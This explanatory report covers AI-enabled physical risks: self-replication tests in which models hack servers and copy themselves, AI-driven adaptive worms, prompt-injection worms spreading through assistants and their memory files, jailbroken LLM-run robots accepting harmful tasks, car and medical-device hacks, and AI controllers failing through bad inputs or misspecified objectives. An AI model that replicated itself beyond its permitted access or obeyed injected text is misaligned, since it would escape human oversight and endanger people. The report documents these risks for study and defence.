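The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers some of the skills a model would need to spread on its own. On 11 simplified tasks testing these skills, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The tasks include passing a bank-style identity check, buying computing power, and copying a model onto a new machine and keeping it there.

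The Institute considers models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" for now, because they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, and the tested models were weakest at the last stages, copying themselves and persisting afterwards. The Institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. Other researchers have seen more than half of tested models try when the experiment put them under pressure and gave them access to a cluster of computers, so whether models attempt replication may depend on the experimental set-up.

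Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Palisade Research later tested the copying stage in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, but did not test whether the copy could remain on the new machine. Excluding runs in which the model refused, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, although it copied a Qwen model because it has no access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

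The copies could also attack other machines. After one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help.

That was a single chain of prepared servers, each with one easy flaw, no defences and a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) ready to run the model. For an outbreak to spread, each copy must produce more than one new copy on average. At a success rate of one in three, each copy would have to find more than three such targets, and hardly any household devices meet those conditions.

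### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, reduced the need for special hardware. They built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A copy on a machine without a GPU sends its prompts to an infected machine that has one, so a cheap device can carry the worm without running the model.

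The worm was released 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and connected devices. After seven days, it had gained administrator control of 23 machines on average and was running on 20. Most break-in attempts failed, usually because the model chose a sensible approach but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again from other machines.

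It also used flaws that were published after the model's training had ended. Given public information about them, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The ability to use known flaws matters more than the ability to discover new ones, on which test results so far conflict. Most device owners are months or years behind on updates, so an attacker rarely needs a new flaw. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

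In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, explained that defenders used to be able to halt a worm by fixing the few flaws it relied on. With a worm that tailors its attack to each device, they have to anticipate many more flaws and bad settings. He also stressed that a person still has to launch such a worm.

The network was close to a best case for the worm because every machine had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from every other, and none ran security software. In the main runs, the worm also used computing power from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test of whether it could set up its model on a captured GPU machine, it succeeded in about 69 percent of 32 attempts.

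It still spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, which in the simple equation corresponds to doubling about once a day. Growth was closer to linear, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that defenders could have stopped the outbreak by cleaning each infected machine within a day and a half. Against Mirai at its fastest, they would have had less than two hours. A company with a security team can probably meet the slower deadline, but most households have nobody who could meet either one.

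Anthropic studied the risk to household devices in October 2026. Its researchers said small models might be only months from spreading between cheap gadgets, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). They based their estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. They expected an AI worm to need days to copy itself. If it doubled every three days and always had new targets, it would go from one device to two million in about nine weeks. That is much slower than Mirai, but it could be fast enough if nobody removes the worm from infected devices.

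Anthropic's researchers called their estimate rough, and Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that nobody had independently verified the work. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*, a reposted press report, describes a test program that divided itself among 15 televisions because a single television was too weak to run it. The report adds that a successful worm would need to be more capable on weak devices than is possible today. Giuseppe Serio of the security vendor Upstream said in Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* that the tests used simplified conditions and did not amount to a real-world AI worm.

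### Persuading people, and persuading their assistants

Some worms spread by tricking people. The ILOVEYOU worm reached millions of computers in 2000 because people opened what looked like a love letter. AI could tailor each message to its recipient. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people. When AI had researched and written the emails by itself, 54 percent of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for generic scam emails. AI's main advantage here is that it can write a million personal letters at very little cost.

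The AI Security Institute has also found that larger models are more persuasive, but it measured attitudes to political issues, and changing those is quite different from getting a person to install a program. And persuasion doesn't help a worm infect devices on which nobody reads messages, such as cameras.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ben Nassi and Ron Bitton showed that text alone could spread from one AI assistant to another. They called their demonstration Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It used prompt injection to make an email assistant copy the text into messages it wrote, which other assistants would then read. The researchers ran the demonstration only inside their own test system.

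Later work studies AI agents that keep notes and use tools. *AgentWorm* (2026) argues that the earlier demonstrations used toy settings and spread only one step, and reports an attack that spread through several agents in a production-scale system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines malicious text saved in the files an agent uses as its memory. The agent rereads the text in later sessions, so closing the conversation does not remove it.

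These worms infect only assistants that read text from strangers and can pass it on without a person's approval. Asking the user to confirm each outgoing message would stop most of the spread, but it would also make the assistant much less useful. When one company runs the assistant for everybody, it can add a filter for all users within hours, much faster than any camera gets fixed, but agents that people run on their own computers can't be fixed centrally like this.

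A text worm could still reach physical equipment if the AI assistant it infects controls any. In 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open the shutters and turn on the boiler in a flat. Google said it had added defences. The text did not copy itself, and nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated text that both spreads by itself and operates household equipment.

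### One program that infects nearly everything

Industry estimates put the number of connected devices at about 6 billion in 2016 and about 20 billion today. At their peaks, Mirai and Kimwolf each controlled roughly one in 10,000 of these devices. A program that infected nearly all of them would have to reach a share thousands of times larger.

Differences between devices explain part of the gap. A program written for a television box will not run on a thermostat with another kind of processor, and many devices sit behind routers that block connections from outside. AI makes the differences less of an obstacle. Guan's worm moved between Linux and Windows, though it did worse on Windows. Industrial equipment looks harder, since Claude needed eight and a half hours and a researcher's help to adapt one attack to a closely related controller. Shared parts help attackers because one flaw can give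 them access to devices from many brands.

Computing power is a tighter limit at present. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A typical television box has 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need six hours to send one copy. Mirai's program was a fraction of a megabyte. Infected devices could instead send queries to a few powerful machines, but this would create a bottleneck because millions of cameras would share perhaps a few thousand GPUs. Anthropic expects smaller models and better chips, which would loosen this limit.

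Speed also makes a worm easy to notice. By its second day, Mirai accounted for half of the login scans of its type that the researchers' decoy devices recorded. A slower worm attracts less attention but gives people longer to respond. The worm that Guan and colleagues built left obvious traces because they deliberately did not teach it to hide, so their experiment is weak evidence of how long a stealthy one would last. They also found that it had no single point of failure. Police have often crippled botnets by seizing their command servers, but that would not work on a worm whose copies can all run without one.

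Even a worm that spread very widely would not necessarily cause physical harm, because most connected devices, such as televisions and cameras, can flood a website with traffic but do not control machinery such as valves. The worm would also need working instructions for the few devices that can hurt someone, and would have to go undetected on every device until the attacker was ready.

An attacker who wants to control many dangerous devices at once might do better to break into a manufacturer's update server than to release a worm. This would give the attacker only one make of device, but it would reach every device of that make in one step, without an outbreak that someone could notice.

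## Remote takeover of vehicles, robots and medical devices

An attacker who controls a manufacturer's update server can injure people only if the manufacturer makes products that can cause injury. A car can run someone over, a robot can knock someone down and an insulin pump can deliver a fatal dose. Security researchers have taken control of all three kinds of device without touching them, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a remote attacker injured someone by taking one over.

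Vehicles, robots and medical devices differ in which functions an attacker can reach over a network and in how many units a single flaw exposes, from one car in a car park to every connected car a company has sold.

### The Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg was driving it. According to PBS, they turned up the music, ran the wipers and then killed the engine, forcing him to stop on a highway as lorries sped past. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Greenberg's account of a later test in an empty lot, where the researchers disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

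A modern car contains dozens of small computers that run the engine, brakes, steering and locks. They exchange messages over a shared internal network called the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. On a basic CAN bus, a computer that receives a command can't check where it came from. The Jeep's entertainment system had a mobile internet connection and a path to this network, so an intruder who broke into that system could send commands to the brakes.

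The researchers could disable the brakes only at lower speeds. They could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse, probably because the car was built to steer itself only while parking. A year later they got past some of these limits, but they did so from a laptop plugged into the car rather than remotely.

The same radio was in many other models, so Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, records that the mobile carrier blocked long-range access on 22 July 2015, one day after Greenberg's article appeared. After that, an attacker had to be within about 30 metres, and only the roughly 3 percent of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot were still exposed. Repairing the cars took much longer, partly because the company mailed the update to owners on USB sticks.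 NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 75 percent of the vehicles had the new software by spring 2016 and almost 99 percent by July 2017.

The regulator also looked for victims and found 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the article appeared, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016). Most reports concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported stalled engines and one reported sudden acceleration, but nobody described the braking or steering effects that the researchers had produced. The regulator confirmed no hacking and recorded no crashes or injuries.

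### Servers that manage every car

More recent research has focused on carmakers' servers. Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg examined 413 vehicle software flaws reported between 2022 and 2024. The share of flaws in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade, according to Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026).

An intruder who breaks into one of these servers can reach every car it manages, but can normally use only the commands available to owners. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw he and Shubham Shah found in November 2024 that would have let an attacker start, stop, unlock and locate any Subaru that used the company's online service in the United States, Canada and Japan. Two years later the pair published similar flaws at two carmakers they did not name. They again gained the functions of the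 owner's app, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*. They could not control steering, brakes or acceleration, as elbalad.news' *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط* notes.

The largest exposure was at Spireon, an American company that tracks vehicles for fleet owners. Curry estimates in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that an intruder could have sent commands to 15.5 million vehicles and disabled the starters of police cars and ambulances in several large cities. This would have endangered patients by keeping ambulances from leaving the station, but it would not have caused crashes, because disabling a starter doesn't stop a moving car.

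In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, carried out a small attack of this kind, using a colleague's login to a system for immobilising the cars of customers who had missed payments. More than 100 cars would not start, or sounded their horns until the owners disconnected the battery. People missed work, but nobody was hurt.

Kaspersky reported a more dangerous flaw in 2025. Its researchers got into a contractor's systems and from there reached the servers that manage all of one manufacturer's connected cars. They could send modified software to a car's communications unit, which is connected to the CAN bus. IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) reports that an attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off the engine while the car was moving. Like the Jeep attack, this could have affected how a car drives, but the attacker would have had access to a whole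 fleet. However, Kaspersky sells security products, and outsiders can't check its claim because it did not name the manufacturer. It also described what attackers could do, not a test on a moving car.

Carmakers can put a gateway computer between the internet connection and the driving systems to forward only permitted kinds of message. The gateway has to let software updates through, so the car should also check that each one carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Kaspersky's researchers could install modified software, so this check evidently failed or did not exist in that fleet.

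A flaw in the car itself usually exposes fewer vehicles than a flaw in the carmaker's servers, but takes longer to fix. In Budapest, researchers took over a Volkswagen ID.4 through its Bluetooth connection and operated the heating, wipers and sunroof. They had to be nearby, and somebody in the car had to accept the connection. Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending out a fix, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. The two unnamed carmakers repaired their servers in about two hours, and Subaru took less than a day, as Paganini (2025) reports in *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars*. Those companies could act quickly because the researchers had told them about the flaws. A hostile intruder would not have warned them, and could have sent a command to every car in much less than two hours.

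AI would add little to most of these attacks. Two carmakers, for example, had left a default password on important servers, so an attacker needed little skill to get in. AI could help more with getting from a car's communications unit to its brakes, which took months of specialist work on the Jeep.

### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan

An attacker needs less knowledge to stop cars remotely than to steer them, and enough stopped cars can block a city. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many stopped cars would block Manhattan.

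The researchers simulated a three-lane road on which each car follows the one in front and changes lanes when that helps, then stopped some of the cars at random. In some runs traffic kept moving slowly around the stalled cars, and in about 85 percent it stopped completely. The runs covered every level of traffic and every share of stalled cars from none to all, so the 85 percent figure is not the probability that an attack would succeed.

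Traffic stopped when stalled cars happened to line up across the whole road. The probability of this is

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(n − 1)]^((ρL)^n)

- P is the probability that stalled cars block every lane.
- n is the number of lanes.
- L is the length of the road.
- ρ (rho) is the number of stalled cars per kilometre in each lane.
- s is 14 metres, twice the length of road that a car occupies in dense traffic. If stalled cars in neighbouring lanes are closer together than this, another car can't squeeze between them.

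The expression (s/L)(2 − s/L) is the chance that two cars placed at random in neighbouring lanes are within a distance s of each other. The outer exponent, (ρL)^n, is the number of ways to pick one stalled car from each lane.

On a two-lane road 1 kilometre long with six stalled cars in each lane, each pair of cars, one from each lane, has a 2.8 percent chance of blocking the road. There are 36 such pairs, so the probability that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.972^36, or about 64 percent. A third lane with another six stalled cars lowers this to 15 percent, because three cars now have to line up. The formula treats the pairs as independent even though some share a car, but it matched the simulations closely and also matched tests that used the recorded positions of real drivers.

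The researchers then took a map of Manhattan and blocked each street at random with the probability the formula gave. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and far fewer intersections had a route to a hospital or fire station. At 20 per kilometre, almost every street was blocked. With 2,500 stalled cars across the island, more than 95 percent of streets stayed open, but in one run the cars blocked over 70 percent of the streets in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

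Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10 percent of the vehicles that Manhattan's roads can hold. According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), stalling 20 percent of cars at rush hour would stop the city's traffic completely, and stalling 10 percent would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10 percent of the cars registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues therefore estimated that a rush-hour attack on any one of these makes would have a more than 40 percent chance of breaking up the network, and that an attack on two would have a more than 95 percent chance. The estimate assumes that every car of the targeted make is connected, has the flaw and stops in its lane. The Jeep recall covered less than a third of the vehicles that Fiat Chrysler sold in the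 United States in those years, because only some had the faulty radio. Drivers who lose power can also sometimes coast to the kerb, and bystanders can push a car aside.

The model treats each street as open or blocked at a single moment, so it leaves out the queues that spread from one street to the next, which would make an attack worse. A later paper by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, found that even a small share of stalled cars causes serious gridlock if they stay long enough. The threshold of 13 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what would block the city at once, but fewer cars could do it over several hours. The researchers made no claim about how likely such an attack is.

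### Robotaxis that stopped together

Driverless taxis have already stopped in large numbers without an attack. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. They could open the doors, but some did not want to step out into fast traffic.

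ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and stopped as a precaution, and that several following drivers ran into the back of them. Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). About 900 of the more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan were apparently unaffected, or were not on the road.

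A driverless car is normally supposed to stop when it can't determine how to proceed. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it blocks traffic when the same problem affects a hundred cars at once. A draft Chinese standard would require the car's own computer to handle a lost connection safely, without relying on remote help.

San Francisco had a similar problem in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to more than 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars are programmed to take turns with other traffic at junctions where the lights are out. Many of them stopped instead and called for remote assistance, which could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* relays an investigation by *Fast Company*, which found almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. Staff had to remove about 60 cars manually. One car held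 up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the fire crew heading to the substation.

These numbers are far smaller than the 2,500 stalled cars that barely affected Manhattan's network in the simulation. But one badly placed car can still endanger someone even when almost all of a city's streets are open. Waymo says its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison does not include patients whose ambulances arrive late.

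Attackers can also trigger emergency stops. In August 2023, people in Poland broadcast the radio signal that orders trains to halt, and about 20 trains stopped. Nobody was hurt, because a train is safe when stopped. An attacker who found the equivalent signal for a robotaxi fleet could cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan without knowing how to drive a car remotely.

### Robots

The Chinese company Unitree sells some of the most widely used robot dogs and humanoids. In September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of several models. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that every G1 humanoid contained the same secret keys, so what an attacker learned from one robot would work on all the others. They still considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

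A hijacked robot could also search for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them over Bluetooth, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). The flaw that makes this possible affected two humanoid models and two robot dog models. Nobody is known to have released such a worm. Bluetooth reaches only tens of metres, so a worm could spread only where many robots work close together, such as in a warehouse or at a trade fair, unless someone carried infected robots between sites.

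The G1 also sent data about its sensors and condition to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. This finding concerned only data leaving the robot, but if a connection like this also carried commands, it could let an attacker reach robots anywhere in the world. In another test, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on the robot. The agent prepared an attack on the manufacturer's cloud service but did not carry it out.

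In 2024, Robey and others at the University of Pennsylvania persuaded robots run by language models to misbehave without breaking into them. They tested a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a Unitree robot dog. With suitably worded requests, they often got the systems to accept every harmful task they tried, such as colliding with pedestrians or carrying a bomb to a chosen place. The tests involved no real bomb and injured nobody. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) warns that robots run by language models inherit those models' weakness to manipulation.

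In 2025 Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues gave language models plain-language descriptions of robot tasks. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and most rated it acceptable to take away someone's mobility aid. The models only judged the tasks in writing, so the study does not show that a robot could carry them out.

In these experiments the person giving the orders already had permission to use the robot, so they are evidence about misuse by an owner more than about remote takeover. An attacker with complete control of a Unitree robot could send commands to the motors directly, without having to persuade a language model. Better refusals would therefore not help against such an attacker, though they would help against a malicious user.

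A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so it could hurt a child or push someone down the stairs, but an adult could often get away or switch it off. Industrial robots are much stronger. They killed at least 41 American workers in ordinary workplace accidents between 1992 and 2017, many of them during maintenance. Factories usually keep such robots behind fences and fit emergency stop buttons that cut the power. These protect workers whether a dangerous command comes from a hacker or a programming mistake.

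### Insulin pumps, pacemakers and patient monitors

In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a stranger could connect by radio to certain older Medtronic insulin pumps. The stranger could then stop a pump from delivering insulin or make it deliver too much, which can cause fatal low blood sugar. Medtronic could not fix these pumps with an update, so it offered replacements to about 4,000 American patients. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm. Some patients had sought out these pumps because the weak security let them connect a home-made system that adjusted their insulin automatically.

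The attacker had to be close to the patient because these pumps used short-range radio and had no internet connection. Another FDA warning, in 2022, covered a newer Medtronic series, for which the attacker had to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with other equipment.

Hospital equipment is easier to reach from a distance because it is often on a shared network. In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, because an intruder on the hospital's network could change the dose. In January 2025 the agency warned about patient monitors made by Contec, a Chinese company. An attacker could alter what the screens displayed and exploit all the vulnerable monitors on one network at once. The danger is that a nurse acts on a false reading or misses a real emergency. The FDA knew of no injuries in either case.

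US authorities described part of the Contec software as a backdoor. Claroty, a company that secures medical equipment, later argued that it was more likely bad design than a deliberate backdoor, but an attacker could exploit it in either case.

Fixing a security flaw in a pacemaker can be a hard decision because the update carries its own risk. In 2017, about 465,000 Americans had Abbott pacemakers that someone nearby could have reprogrammed. Past experience suggested that 0.003 percent of the devices would stop working during the update. At that rate, updating every device would have disabled about 14 pacemakers, while there were no known attacks. Patients had to get the update in a clinic, where doctors could keep their hearts beating if the pacemaker failed, but the FDA still left the decision to patients and their doctors.

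Ordinary software faults have already injured insulin pump users. In 2024 Tandem, an American manufacturer, recalled a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the battery of the connected pump. Some pumps shut down sooner than their users expected, and the FDA counted 224 injuries and no deaths. The faulty update had reached thousands of people, as a malicious one would.

### Why there are demonstrations but no known victims

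Patients have suffered less harm from attacks on medical devices than researchers have shown is possible, in large part because the attacker has to be nearby. Anyone close enough to attack an insulin pump by radio is close enough to use a simpler weapon. A radio attack is more useful mainly when the killer wants the death to look natural, so heads of state have more reason to worry than most people. In 2007 doctors disabled the wireless function of US Vice President Dick Cheney's implanted heart device because of this risk.

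Few attackers would gain anything from injuring a stranger in a car. Thieves break into cars' electronics to steal cars they can sell, and stalkers misuse apps to find out where someone is. Server flaws are well suited to both. A state might want to injure many people during a war, but in peacetime it has the same reasons to hold back as it does with attacks on utilities.

Most of these flaws also became public because researchers reported them, and companies usually had a fix or a workaround ready by then. Mechanical design can also limit the harm. In most cars, the brake pedal still pushes fluid to the wheels if the electronics fail. An insulin pump can't deliver more than its reservoir holds, although a full reservoir holds far more than a fatal dose.

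As with industrial accidents, some victims may have gone unrecognised. A coroner may attribute a death from low blood sugar to the patient's own mistake, and an insulin pump's dose record may not show who ordered each dose. But an attack that injured hundreds of people in one day would be hard to miss.

### One victim or thousands

There is strong evidence that a remote attacker could kill one person, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could injure people across a whole fleet at once. Researchers have disabled a real car's brakes and shown that they could control insulin pumps, and the remaining obstacles to killing one person are mostly effort and distance. Intruders could have unlocked or immobilised millions of cars, and robotaxis have stopped together by accident, but such events would mostly cause disruption. Only Kaspersky's audit describes a route to the driving functions of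 an entire fleet.

The closest real event is the attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024, when thousands of pagers exploded within minutes of receiving a message. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. In total, the explosions killed dozens of people and injured about 3,000. Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them, so the attack is not evidence that hackers could do the same with ordinary electronics. But it shows that one message can injure thousands of people at once if the devices receiving it are dangerous enough and all respond.

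Cars are already dangerous, so manufacturers need to prevent a single command from controlling all of them. Vivek and colleagues suggest splitting a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks, each with 5 percent of the cars. An attack on one network would then have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts. A manufacturer can also send updates to a small group of cars first and watch for problems, although an intruder who controls the update server could skip that stage. Blocking each car from installing software while it is moving is safer, provided that the intruder can't change that rule remotely.

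## AI systems that misread their inputs while running equipment

Software that drives a car can make it hit someone without the break-in an intruder would need. An AI controller has access and command, two of the six steps from cause to harm, from the start. Whether a mistake injures anyone then depends on its physical effect, the remaining protection and who is nearby.

Such mistakes may happen because conditions differ from those in the training data or because a sensor gives false readings. The system's objective may also omit a safety limit, so the system does harm while working exactly as its developers specified. Somebody may also plant instructions in text the system reads, which is called prompt injection.

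### How much AI controls and how much it advises

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of AI directly controlling equipment. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at nearly 3,800 vehicles. Each vehicle steers and brakes by itself, and remote staff only respond to its queries or occasionally give it directions.

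Industrial plants use AI mostly for advice, such as warnings of anomalies and predictions of when a machine will need maintenance, but some AI systems control equipment directly. Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, and in 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. How much equipment AI controls directly is uncertain, but CISA expects suppliers to sell more devices whose built-in AI can change how equipment is controlled.

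### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or as travelling with the traffic in the next lane, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

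This was a design fault as much as a failure of recognition. An AI system is likely to change its label for an object in the dark, but her movement across the road was a warning however the system labeled her.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the system did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

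When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Police calculated that it could slow at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so stopping would have taken 19.3² / (2 × 9), or about 21 metres. If the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take effect, the car would have hit her at roughly 19 mph, a speed that most pedestrians survive.

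An operator sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through weak oversight and a failure to address automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works.

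Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which left one distracted person as the main protection. After the crash, Uber turned Volvo's system back on and changed its own software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes and to allow hard braking even when a collision is unavoidable.

### School buses and floodwater

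On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The car had stopped correctly, but it drove past the bus after the assistant wrongly answered no. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

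Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said every car had it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A change to driving software is a less certain fix than changing a default password, because it may work in the situations that engineers tested and fail in slightly different ones.

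Failures on flooded roads are closer to the classic problem of unfamiliar conditions. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo came to an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit and did not stop completely. The regulator said the cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then keep going. The whole fleet had the defect, and the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business. The regulator did not say whether a lack of floods in the training data was to blame. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day, which did not require training the software to judge water first.

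Automatic braking has also limited harm. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and she had minor injuries.

Unfamiliar conditions could be a worse problem in industrial plants. CISA points out that extreme conditions that affect safety are hard to capture in training data. A well-run refinery may operate for years without coming near a dangerous pressure, so its records contain almost nothing about the conditions in which a mistake would matter most.

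### Sensors that give false readings

The deadliest recent example of a false reading involved conventional software. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program, MCAS, that pitched the aircraft down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the program used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings, the program pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. An AI controller relying on a single sensor could have made the same mistake.

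Slow sensor drift is harder to notice. Suppose the temperature sensor in the flats' hot water pipe starts to read too low, and the error grows by 0.1 degrees every week. The controller keeps the reading at 45 degrees, so the water reaches 50.2 degrees after a year and more than 60 after three, hot enough to cause a serious burn within seconds. An alarm that uses the same sensor never sounds, because the reading stays at 45. A second sensor would reveal the drift, unless it had the same fault.

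In that example, a reading that is off by five degrees makes the water five degrees too hot. A learned controller can be less predictable, because it combines many inputs in ways its developers did not write down, and a small disturbance can have a large effect. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long on a 35 mph speed sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. The researchers braked long before the car reached that speed, and a newer version of the camera did not misread the sign.

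Altered inputs can also affect AI used to run power grids. In 2019 Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang fed false temperatures to programs that forecast electricity demand. In their simulations, an attacker could push the forecast up or down without knowing how the program worked, and the errors raised costs or forced the operator to disconnect customers. The false data came through an online weather service, so the attacker did not need access to the grid company.

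Suppose that each one-degree drop in temperature adds 300 MW to a country's electricity demand. If the temperatures used in a forecast were 3 degrees too warm, the forecast would be 900 MW too low. That is not far below the sudden 1,027 MW rise that triggered load shedding in the British simulation. But a forecasting error usually emerges over hours, and operators can compare the forecast with actual demand and start more generators. The danger would be greater if a program acted on the forecast automatically and left too little reserve running.

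### When the objective leaves out a limit

An AI controller can have perfect sensors and still cause harm if its developers told it to pursue the wrong thing. Suppose the landlord installs one to heat the water tank for the flats, with this objective:

minimise (energy cost + penalty for complaints)

The controller learns that tenants are content with water at 42 degrees, so it lowers the tank to that temperature from 60. Heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the tank and the room. If the room is at 20 degrees, that difference shrinks from 40 degrees to 22, and heat loss falls by 45 percent. Nobody complains, and the landlord's reports show excellent performance.

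Legionella bacteria multiply in water between about 20 and 45 degrees Celsius, so safety guidance recommends storing hot water at 60. The bacteria cause a lung disease that kills roughly one in ten people who catch it. The controller's objective contains no term for bacteria, so it is not penalized for letting them grow.

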